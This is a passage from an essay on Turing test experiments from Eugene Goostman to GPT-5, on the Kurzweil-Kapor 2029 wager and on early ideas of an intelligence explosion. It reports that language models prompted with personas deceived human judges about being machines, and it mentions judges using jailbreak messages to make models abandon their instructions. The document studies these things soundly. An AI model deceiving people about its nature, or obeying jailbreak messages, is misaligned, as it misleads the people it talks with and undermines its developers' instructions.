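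Rapaport doesn't keep strictly to this position. His list of things that language models lack includes some that a judge could check in conversation, such as remembering what someone has told them, and others that no judge could see. For instance, he grants that some models seem to ask questions, but doubts whether real curiosity prompts them. He also says that models draw inferences without a reasoning module, though he connects this with a visible fault, that they can infer a falsehood as easily as a truth. He admits that the models' abilities advance almost daily and that they may already do some of the things on his list, so the list doesn't reliably show what they can't do now.

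Rapaport's distinction between two kinds of judge is more durable. He takes it from Dennett, who contrasted "friendly conversation" with "aggressive probing". A credulous judge has an ordinary chat and either can't tell the machine from a person or doesn't try. An incredulous judge is an expert who looks for particular weaknesses. Rapaport thinks language models have passed the test with the credulous public but not with incredulous judges. He advises judges to err on the side of incredulity, although Turing did not want expert judges.

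## Short tests from Eugene Goostman to GPT-5

The best-known Turing tests of recent years used judges with no special training, and most gave them only a few minutes. Several led to claims that a machine had passed, but the rules and pass marks varied between tests. The tests used both of Turing's formats: the three-party test, in which the judge picks the human out of a pair, and the two-party test, in which the judge questions one candidate at a time.

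### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The Loebner Prize contest ran from 1991 to 2019. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the best chatbot each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The organisers also offered a silver medal and $25,000 for fooling half the judges in a three-party test, and a gold medal and $100,000 for passing a version that required a robot body. They tried games of 5 to 25 minutes, but no program won silver or gold. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the contest a publicity stunt that did not help the field.

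Three programmers created the chatbot Eugene Goostman in St Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and came second in the 2005 and 2008 contests. At another competition in 2012, it convinced 29 per cent of the judges that it was human. In June 2014, at a University of Reading event marking the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, it convinced 33 per cent of the judges in five-minute chats. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, declared that it had passed the Turing test.

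The pass mark of 30 per cent comes from Turing's forecast for the year 2000. Goostman missed it by one point in 2012 and passed two years later, although judges had hardly changed their opinion of it. At best, the 2014 result fulfilled Turing's prediction fourteen years late, and two-thirds of the judges weren't fooled.

Critics objected to the use of a forecast as a pass mark and to the chatbot's persona as a foreign child. A judge who notices clumsy English or ignorance of a well-known fact would normally suspect a program, but might excuse either in a foreign child. Temtsin and colleagues think the persona made the jury more tolerant of the chatbot's limited conversation.

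### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported a much larger experiment. Jones and Bergen released the first results as a preprint in 2025 and published the full study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competing with the machine. The judge saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes to question both candidates. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so the judge sent each candidate only about four.

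The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and the 1960s program ELIZA, which served as a check that judges could spot a weak opponent. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each took the test with two prompts (the written instructions a language model receives before a conversation). The shorter prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. All the machines paused before replying so that their speed wouldn't expose them.

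A machine's win rate is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks it as the human. GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73 per cent with the persona and 36 per cent without it. LLaMa had 56 per cent with the persona and 38 per cent without it. ELIZA had 23 per cent, and GPT-4o, which played only without the persona, had 21 per cent.

Five minutes is very little time for two conversations, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and a fixed length of 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages. Across 396 games, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59 per cent and LLaMa 56 per cent, both with the persona prompt, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. Even with three times as long to talk, judges couldn't reliably tell either language model from the human.

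### One set of results, several pass marks

The table gives the win rates from the five-minute games and applies two pass marks to the combined figures: the 30 per cent used for Eugene Goostman, and the 50 per cent a machine would score if judges guessed at random.

| System | Students | Prolific participants | All games | 30% mark | 50% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Pass | Pass |
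| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | Pass | Pass |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | Pass | Fail |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | Fail | Fail |

Four of the six systems pass at a threshold of 30 per cent, and two pass at 50 per cent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass only at the lower threshold, as judges correctly picked the human over each of them in more than six games out of ten. The choice of judges can also matter. If only the students had taken part, LLaMa with the persona would have passed at 30 per cent but failed at 50.

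The lower mark, 30 per cent, is so low that ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, nearly reached it. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games against the Prolific participants, and with two more wins people could have claimed the same success for it as for Eugene Goostman.

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent, meaning that chance could easily account for any shortfall. LLaMa's 45 per cent among the students therefore counted as a pass. The rule's weakness is that passing is easier in a small experiment, which can miss a real difference. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42 per cent of its 76 games against Prolific participants, which was not significantly below half. Had it won the same percentage of 300 games, the shortfall would have been significant.

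This doesn't affect the main result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, because its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups. ELIZA's low score also makes it unlikely that the judges were guessing all the time.

In a two-party test, 50 per cent has no such clear meaning, because a trusting judge can call every candidate human. The score of real people is a better standard. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier two-party test in which judges judged GPT-4 human in 49.7 per cent of games and real people human in 66 per cent. GPT-4 would have easily passed with a pass mark of 30 per cent and narrowly failed with one of 50, but it scored well below real people.

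The same problem affects "Human or Not?", an online game from 2023 in which some 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. The models fooled players in 40 per cent of their games, which is a pass by Goostman's standard of 30 per cent but not by the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random.

### What the judges asked

Turing's sample questions covered poetry, arithmetic and chess. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent, asking about a candidate's day or job, and explored opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they simply asked whether the candidate was human. (These figures add up to more than 100 because a judge could do several things in one game.)

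The popular questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because language models have learnt from huge amounts of writing about such things. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges in other ways, so the figures don't prove that the tricks themselves worked.

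When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing mistake or a casual phrase. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they relied on how directly a candidate answered questions, or on a candidate not knowing something, since a language model may show more knowledge than a person would. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed rude or sarcastic and they expected AI to be polite.

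Judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others. This is some evidence that a better-informed public would not have identified the machines either, but the participants rated their own knowledge, and probably few were specialists. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback. Practice with feedback seems especially promising, because these participants never learnt after a game whether they had been right.

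### A test of human likeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is better understood as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems than as a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, lack of intelligence might have seemed the main thing that would expose a machine. Computers have since become so good at calculation and factual questions that doing well at them no longer suggests a human. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Bergen says in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

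This helps to explain why judges chose GPT-4.5 over real people nearly three times out of four. Judges compare each candidate with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. A machine that fits their idea of a person better than the real person does will win, even if that idea is wrong. As people become more familiar with chatbots, their expectations will change, so the same machine could score differently in a few years.

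A win rate of 73 per cent also raises a problem for the claim that judges could not tell the machine from the human. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human 73 per cent of the time, so judges noticed a real difference between the candidates but misread it. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this objection and reply that some people also seem more human than others, so judges might well favour one candidate in a contest between two people. That is a reasonable defence of counting the result as a win, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a successful machine must be indistinguishable from a person.

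They also deny that the models succeeded through simple tricks alone, since a machine has to seem more human than about half the people it competes with. This argument is less persuasive, because the persona prompt advised the models on how to behave and the human foils received no such advice. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. That experiment would be easy to run and would show how much of the machine's advantage came from the role.

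Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, looked for differences that human judges had misread or missed. They gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asked them to identify the conversation between two people in each pair. The original human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right in 78 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, in 89 per cent.

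The persona also lowered Claude's accuracy, from 96 to 59 per cent, while human accuracy fell from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona. But it was right about ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, while Claude was right every time, so GPTZero is better at recognising language models than machines in general. Hager and colleagues warn that the best automated judges came out after the models they were judging and may have been trained on similar text.

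In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons why judges may fail to identify the machine. The machine's writing may be so close to human writing that no judge could do better than guess, or it may contain clues that human judges don't use. To find out which, they showed more than 3,800 participants pairs of answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. In each pair, a person wrote one answer and a GPT model wrote the other.

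People did better than chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but found GPT-5 harder to detect. A simple statistical model could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones about 93 per cent of the time, using features such as punctuation and typing mistakes. The judges saw only single answers and could not ask follow-up questions. Even so, both studies suggest that people misjudge mainly because they overlook or misread clues. Whether a machine passes may therefore depend heavily on who is judging.

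### The test that caught GPT-4

Temtsin and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result. They ran their test in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with judges and candidates in separate rooms and no time limit. They used GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and excluded judges who worked in or studied computer science or philosophy. The judges correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

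The researchers also ran 37 games of Turing's original version, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The men fooled the judges in 21 of them, or 57 per cent. On Copeland's reading of Turing, a machine has to match that score, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 3 per cent.

This 57 per cent is not a reliable standard for the earlier table, where GPT-4.5 with the persona would exceed it and LLaMa, at 56 per cent, would fall just short. It came from a particular group of judges and players, and San Diego students might have produced a different figure. With only 37 games, it was also not significantly different from 50 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues still recommend playing the man-woman game, because it is closest to what Turing described.

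Judges took about 14 minutes on average to decide between the person and the machine, and 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers reported passes. They think a limit can push judges towards simpler strategies, and that a chatbot can use up the judge's time by writing long answers.

Temtsin and colleagues' own figures do little to support this explanation. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, but judges made only one mistake in the games against the machine, so a relationship would have been hard to detect. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. Temtsin and colleagues also describe another researcher's seven-minute test of ChatGPT-4, in which judges identified the machine in nine games out of ten.

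### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in another three-party game without a time limit. They expected it to fail because language models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They registered this prediction before analysing the results.

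In 36 games, judges gave 17 correct final verdicts (47 per cent) and 16 wrong ones. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges had marked themselves uncertain. Judges had done no better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the model had passed.

Whether ChatGPT 5.2 passed again depends on the pass mark. It won 16 of the 36 games, or 44 per cent, which is above a 30 per cent mark, below a 50 per cent mark and not significantly different from what guessing would give. The sample is also small. About half of the 33 judges who reached a decision were right, but a group whose true accuracy was 60 per cent would do no better than this about one time in five. The test is good evidence that judges could not catch the model nearly every time, as they had caught GPT-4-Turbo, but much weaker evidence that they could do no better than guess.

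Many judges were misled by their idea of what machines can't do. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Two of those verdicts were right, fifteen were wrong and six were undecided. Language has been the most reliable clue in other settings that Segersven and Henttonen describe, where people try to pass as members of a group they don't belong to. Human outsiders often get the local way of speaking wrong, but ChatGPT 5.2 used colloquial Finnish well enough to fool people who had grown up with it.

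### Separating the model, the prompt and the rules

The experiments differed in several ways, so the gap between GPT-4-Turbo's 3 per cent and GPT-4.5's 73 per cent has no single explanation.

The effect of the prompt is the easiest to measure, because Jones and Bergen tested the same two models under the same rules with and without the persona, and assigned opponents at random. The persona added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's win rate and 18 to LLaMa's, raising both from clearly below the 50 per cent pass mark to above it.

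The prompt may also have hurt GPT-4-Turbo's performance in the New Zealand test. Temtsin and colleagues told it to pose as a student, but also to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical mistakes. People chatting casually seldom write like that. The researchers did not try another prompt, so we don't know how much a better one would have helped.

Some people regard heavy prompting as cheating, because whoever wrote the instructions deserves part of the credit. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would admit to being an AI. But they accept that the models could not easily work out on their own how to seem human. The Finnish test suggests that this may be changing. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt, and it recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations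 and forgetting details. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model by removing a clue, though they could not say how much.

The choice of model also mattered, but mainly when the prompt was good. GPT-4.5 beat LLaMa by 17 points when both used the persona, but the two were about level without it. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. An older model with a poor prompt is therefore likely to do badly even in a five-minute test, although GPT-4o's 21 per cent was well above GPT-4-Turbo's 3 per cent.

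Jones and Bergen report that in an earlier two-party study, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54 per cent of games and GPT-4o in 77 per cent. GPT-4o's score was 56 points higher than in the three-party test, but in the two-party study it had a persona and an easier format, with no human competitor. Readers can't tell from these figures which difference mattered more.

The best evidence on the effect of the time limit comes from LLaMa, which used the persona against Prolific participants in both five-minute and 15-minute games. Its win rate fell from 65 per cent in the shorter games to 56 per cent in the longer ones. The extra time may have helped judges somewhat, but the nine-point difference could also be due to chance. GPT-5's 59 per cent was well below GPT-4.5's score, but the model and the time limit had both changed, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the time limit.

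In a Finnish experiment, removing the time limit did not expose the model. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions, and each participant acted as judge and human foil at the same time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in a long, continuous interrogation, such as the two-hour test that Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor chose for their bet.

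Overall, these comparisons suggest that the model and prompt explain GPT-4-Turbo's failure better than the time limit does. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models because they regard recent progress as incremental. The results for GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 make that doubtful. A direct test would repeat the New Zealand experiment with a current model and a good persona, using the same rooms, the same kind of judges and no time limit.

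### Friends and voices

Stricter rules could also give the judge more evidence. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could pass as a particular person. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had the researcher's friends and colleagues judge it in conversations of up to ten minutes. The judges picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the system competed with a friend also imitating the researcher, and judges preferred the system in seven.

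Neither score differs significantly from chance, and with so few rounds only a very large difference would have shown up. The game also steered players towards a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to discourage questions about shared memories, which a suspicious friend would ask.

Machines did far worse when people could hear them. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that hold spoken conversations, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. They recorded dialogues of about 20 to 60 seconds between these systems and volunteers, and 397 listeners made 2,968 judgements. The listeners thought the systems were human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

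Listeners recognised the systems mainly by their voices, which had a mechanical rhythm, misplaced emphasis and few of the breaths and "ums" of ordinary speech. They rated the systems' logic and memory of the conversation close to the human level. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who knew it least. Jones and Bergen did not find this difference in written chat.

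The listeners could not ask questions, which should have made the machines' task easier. The researchers also removed recordings in which a system admitted to being a machine. They concluded that no system had passed, since none reached 50 per cent. The best system would have passed by one percentage point under the standard used for Eugene Goostman.

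## The Kurzweil–Kapor wager on 2029

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, agreed on a much longer test than any of these. They bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass it by the end of 2029. It was the first wager in Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) contains Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass and both men's reasons for their positions. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights charity Kapor helped to found, if he wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

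Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) quotes him recalling that the date alarmed people and that Stanford held a conference of 1,000 people to discuss it. He says they agreed it would happen but thought it would take 100 years instead of 30.

### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 operations per connection per second, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for the whole brain. He expected ordinary silicon chips to match this before 2020. He relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which computing power grows exponentially because a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, as when vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced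 vacuum tubes.

The hardware forecast has held up well. According to RIA Novosti, engineers now measure computer speed in exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, and one exaflop is 50 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. But a calculation on a chip is not the same as a signal between neurons, so this speed doesn't show that such a computer can do everything a brain does.

Kurzweil considered the software harder than the hardware and expected engineers to develop it by copying the brain. He wrote that scientists had already worked out about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells could map its connections from inside the capillaries. He thought the brain's initial design was simple enough to copy because the human genome, without its repetitions, holds only about 23 million bytes of information. The brain has 100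 trillion connections, so he reasoned that most of its complexity must come from growth and experience. A machine built on the same principles would also need an education, which it could get by reading all human literature and millions of websites.

Developers of language models trained them on text almost from the start, without the brain scans Kurzweil expected. If he wins, he will have been right about the date and computing power but largely wrong about the method. His win would therefore lend less support to forecasts that depend on the same reasoning, such as his prediction of a singularity in 2045.

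### Kapor's case

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) starts his argument from what people are like. They have bodies, perceive and act on their surroundings, have emotions that shape what they can think, and are conscious. A judge may ask about any of these aspects of human life, which a machine has not experienced.

The machine would therefore have to learn about human life second-hand, and Kapor thought books couldn't teach it enough. Most knowledge of physical and emotional experience is tacit, meaning people have it without putting it into words. A machine that had read a whole library would still have gaps, and "a smart judge bent on exposing it" would find them. Kapor also pointed to the field's record of over-optimism, including the 1980s boom and eventual bust in expert systems, which were programs meant to match human specialists.

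In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people. He agreed that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but saw no reason why engineers couldn't reproduce it. He said the test measures performance, so to pass, a machine needs only the abilities that go with being conscious, such as reflecting on itself.

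Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge is weaker than it was in 2002, because in the short tests the judges' questions about human experiences did little to expose the language models. People seem to have written down more of their experience than Kapor supposed, or a machine needs less of it to sound convincing. But most of those judges were making small talk, and nobody has yet tested the argument with the kind of judge Kapor had in mind, a clever one with plenty of time.

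### The rules

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, which Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor. Each trial has three judges and four candidates (one computer and three human foils). Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation, and all four candidates may invent their life stories.

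Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.

The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and each candidate is scored by the middle (median) of its three ranks. The computer's median must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three foils. In the invented example below, the computer fails.

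| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Even if Judges 1 and 2 both called this computer human, which would satisfy the first condition, it doesn't pass, because its median rank of 2 equals Foil C's but is below those of the other two foils. If Judge 3 had swapped the ranks of the computer and Foil A, the computer's median would have risen to 3, matching Foil B's and beating Foil C's, which is enough to pass. The ranking makes it harder for a computer to win with judges who call almost everyone human, because they still have to put the candidates in order.

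### What the committee has to decide

A committee of three will run the test. Kurzweil and Kapor will each serve on it or send a representative, and together they will choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree on one, the foundation will choose. If the two sides disagree on a question, the third member will probably have the deciding vote.

The committee picks the judges and foils "using its best judgment". The rules neither require judges to know anything about AI nor exclude experts. The choice of judges could decide the bet, since a psychology student and a language model researcher would ask very different questions. The committee also writes the judges' instructions, so it can choose whether to tell them that exactly one candidate is a computer.

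The definition of a human creates another difficulty. Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, and using an external computer counts as enhancement. A judge therefore could not paste a conversation into GPTZero, the detector that outperformed human judges on Jones and Bergen's transcripts. A strict reading might even exclude people who rely on chatbots at work. That would have excluded hardly anyone in 2002, but by 2029 the committee may have to interpret the definition generously to find any judges.

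The largest gap is the lack of a rule for combining the results of a session's trials, of which there must be at least three. The committee could require the computer to pass every trial or most of them. Kurzweil might argue that one is enough, because he wins if a computer "passes the Turing Test, as described above", and the description covers a single set of interviews and votes. Kapor could reply that the minimum of three would then have no purpose.

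Kurzweil and Kapor can amend the rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. The rules can be changed only if they are inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

### The chance of convincing two judges

A simple calculation shows how much the missing rule matters. Suppose that each judge has the same probability, *p*, of calling the computer human, and that the judges decide independently. All three call it human with probability *p*³. Exactly two do so with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any one of the three could be the dissenter. The chance of convincing at least two is the sum of these:

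3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is 0.5, the computer's chance of winning a majority of the judges is also 50 per cent. If *p* is 0.73, that chance is about 82 per cent. A majority vote therefore helps a computer with a better than even chance of convincing each judge and hurts one with a worse than even chance.

The next table extends the calculation to a session of three trials, assuming that the trials are independent. It leaves out the ranking, which could only lower the computer's chances.

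| Chance with each judge (*p*) | Passes one given trial | Passes all three | Passes at least two | Passes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 22% | 1% | 12% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.73 | 82% | 55% | 92% | 99% |

If one successful trial were enough, a computer that convinced 30 per cent of judges would satisfy this part of the test about half the time. If all three trials had to succeed, a computer that convinced 73 per cent of judges would satisfy it slightly more than half the time.

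GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games is not a good value for *p*, because the judges had a different task. They had to choose which of two candidates was human, whereas the judges in the wager give a separate verdict on each of four candidates and may call them all human. A perfect imitation would win half of Jones and Bergen's games, but its score in the wager would depend on how readily the judges call anyone human.

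In the two-party test that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, judges called real people human 66 per cent of the time. If the wager's judges were equally suspicious, a perfect imitation, or a real person in the computer's place, would convince at least two of the three in 73 per cent of trials and fail in the other 27 per cent. If the judges were instead told to name exactly one candidate as the computer and could only guess, each would wrongly name a human three times out of four. This change in instructions would raise the same machine's chance of convincing at least two judges from 73 to 84 per cent.

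The judges and the time also differ. Even in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a judge had about seven and a half minutes for each candidate, one-sixteenth of what the wager allows. A machine that stays consistent for seven minutes may contradict itself in the second hour. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a machine that fools ordinary people may not fool a trained judge. The committee can appoint trained judges, and Kapor's side has good reason to ask for them.

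The judges are also unlikely to be independent. They all question the same computer, and if it has a weakness that experts know about, all three may look for it. If they always agreed, the chance of convincing two of them would be *p*, and the majority vote would make no difference. The short tests therefore don't provide a value for *p*.

### Too capable or too honest to pass

Some followers of the bet think Kurzweil could lose even if machines become as intelligent as he expected. In the comments on *AGI When?*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, one user argues that Kurzweil would lose by the letter of the rules because nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The same user recalls a suggestion that Kapor would break the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory when a machine was obviously smarter than a human.

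A machine could fail the test by showing too much ability or by admitting that it is a machine. If it failed because its developers had trained it to admit this, the failure would not measure its intelligence. Such honesty is unlikely to decide the bet, because written instructions were enough to make ordinary commercial models pose as people in the short tests. Kurzweil may also choose the computer for a session that he calls, so he needs only one capable system whose developers will let it pose as a person.

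Kurzweil can't easily complain if a brilliant machine fails the test because it knows too much to pass as human. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and Kurzweil expected something similar. He pointed out that even people find it harder to defend a false life story than a true one, so a machine would "need to surpass native human intelligence" to pass, and he added that this was what he was betting on.

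Such a failure would still show only that the machine lacked one skill, acting like an ordinary person for two hours at a time. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by the group Samotsvety, similarly says that judges might be able to tell an AI from a person long after AI had transformed the economy. The commenter adds that a machine could also pass and have little economic effect, perhaps because it cost more than human workers or because regulation kept it out.

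If the best system of 2029 failed only because it was too honest, Kurzweil could ask to amend the rules, arguing that the test no longer served Turing's aim. But any amendment would need Kapor's consent, and he could reasonably answer that both men had signed up for a test of impersonation.

### Where the bet stands

Neither man thought that Eugene Goostman had settled the bet in 2014. Kurzweil chatted with the program himself, and Business Insider printed part of the exchange. The program kept replying that he hadn't told it where he lived, although he had several times. In a statement reprinted by Integral Options (2014), Kurzweil wrote that "the era of premature announcements" had begun. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kapor replied "Not at all" when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to decide the bet.

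Kurzweil had long expected that the Turing test would not be settled cleanly. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a piece from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he invented a news report in which scientists celebrate the first pass and a lifelong critic admits defeat. He then said that such coverage would almost certainly not appear.

Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that Kurzweil's 2024 book still gives 2029 as the date when computers will reach human-level intelligence. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he now thinks the forecast may be conservative. Kapor does not appear to have conceded. The bet's page showed no winner in April 2026, and there is no public sign that anyone has held an official session. Kurzweil can call one at any time if he finds the money, and the rules provide for a final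 session in 2029.

By November 2025, 525 people had answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus, and together they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. Manifold users were much less confident. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 per cent in July 2025, and two similar questions listed on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52 and 55 per cent that November. All these figures predate the models released in 2026, and opinion may since have changed.

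Metaculus also has a question about a test that sounds stricter, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Adversarial" means that the judges are trying to expose the machine. The median forecast was 4 December 2028 in February 2025, but by October it had moved to 10 May 2029. The October forecasts also gave a 25 per cent chance that no machine would pass before October 2033. The forecasters' probability of a pass by the end of 2029 must therefore have been between 50 and 75 per cent, at least ten points below the 85 per cent for the wager.

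Both figures can be right only if the wager's test is easier to pass than the "long, informed, adversarial" one, or if Kapor might concede without a test. The figures may also differ because different people answered. Only 175 people had forecast the date of the stricter test, about a third as many as had forecast the wager.

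## The singularity as machines improving machines

A computer could win Kurzweil's wager by imitating a person for two hours at a time, without designing anything. An intelligence explosion depends on machines' ability to design better machines, whether or not they can pass for human.

Turing came close to this idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme produced in Manchester. He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip people, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. His argument did not involve machines building their own successors.

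The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technology and ways of life changing ever faster, as if history were approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam didn't make clear which of them had chosen the word, and he didn't mention intelligent machines. Vinge, who popularized the term, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

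### Good's argument

Good described the loop as early as 1959, in the report *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He expected machines to then take over every problem in science and technology. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

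His best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper often dated to 1965. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
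4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, so it can't be false, but someone still has to build such a machine. The second is hard to deny, although producing a machine also takes factories, materials and experiments. The third holds if the machine is compared with individual people. But thousands of specialists contribute to a modern computer, and a machine that outdoes each of them might not outdo all of them together. Running many copies of the machine could close that gap. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but this fourth step is the doubtful one and most needs an argument, because "better" doesn't specify how much better.

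In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had given a reason to expect rapid progress. He suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. If he was right about the costs, machines would advance from ordinary human intelligence to genius with little delay.

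Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, meaning one that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. His median date was therefore no later than 2000, around the time Turing expected a computer to be able to mislead three judges in ten for five minutes. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also predicted that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted on organism.earth).

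### Vinge's limit to prediction

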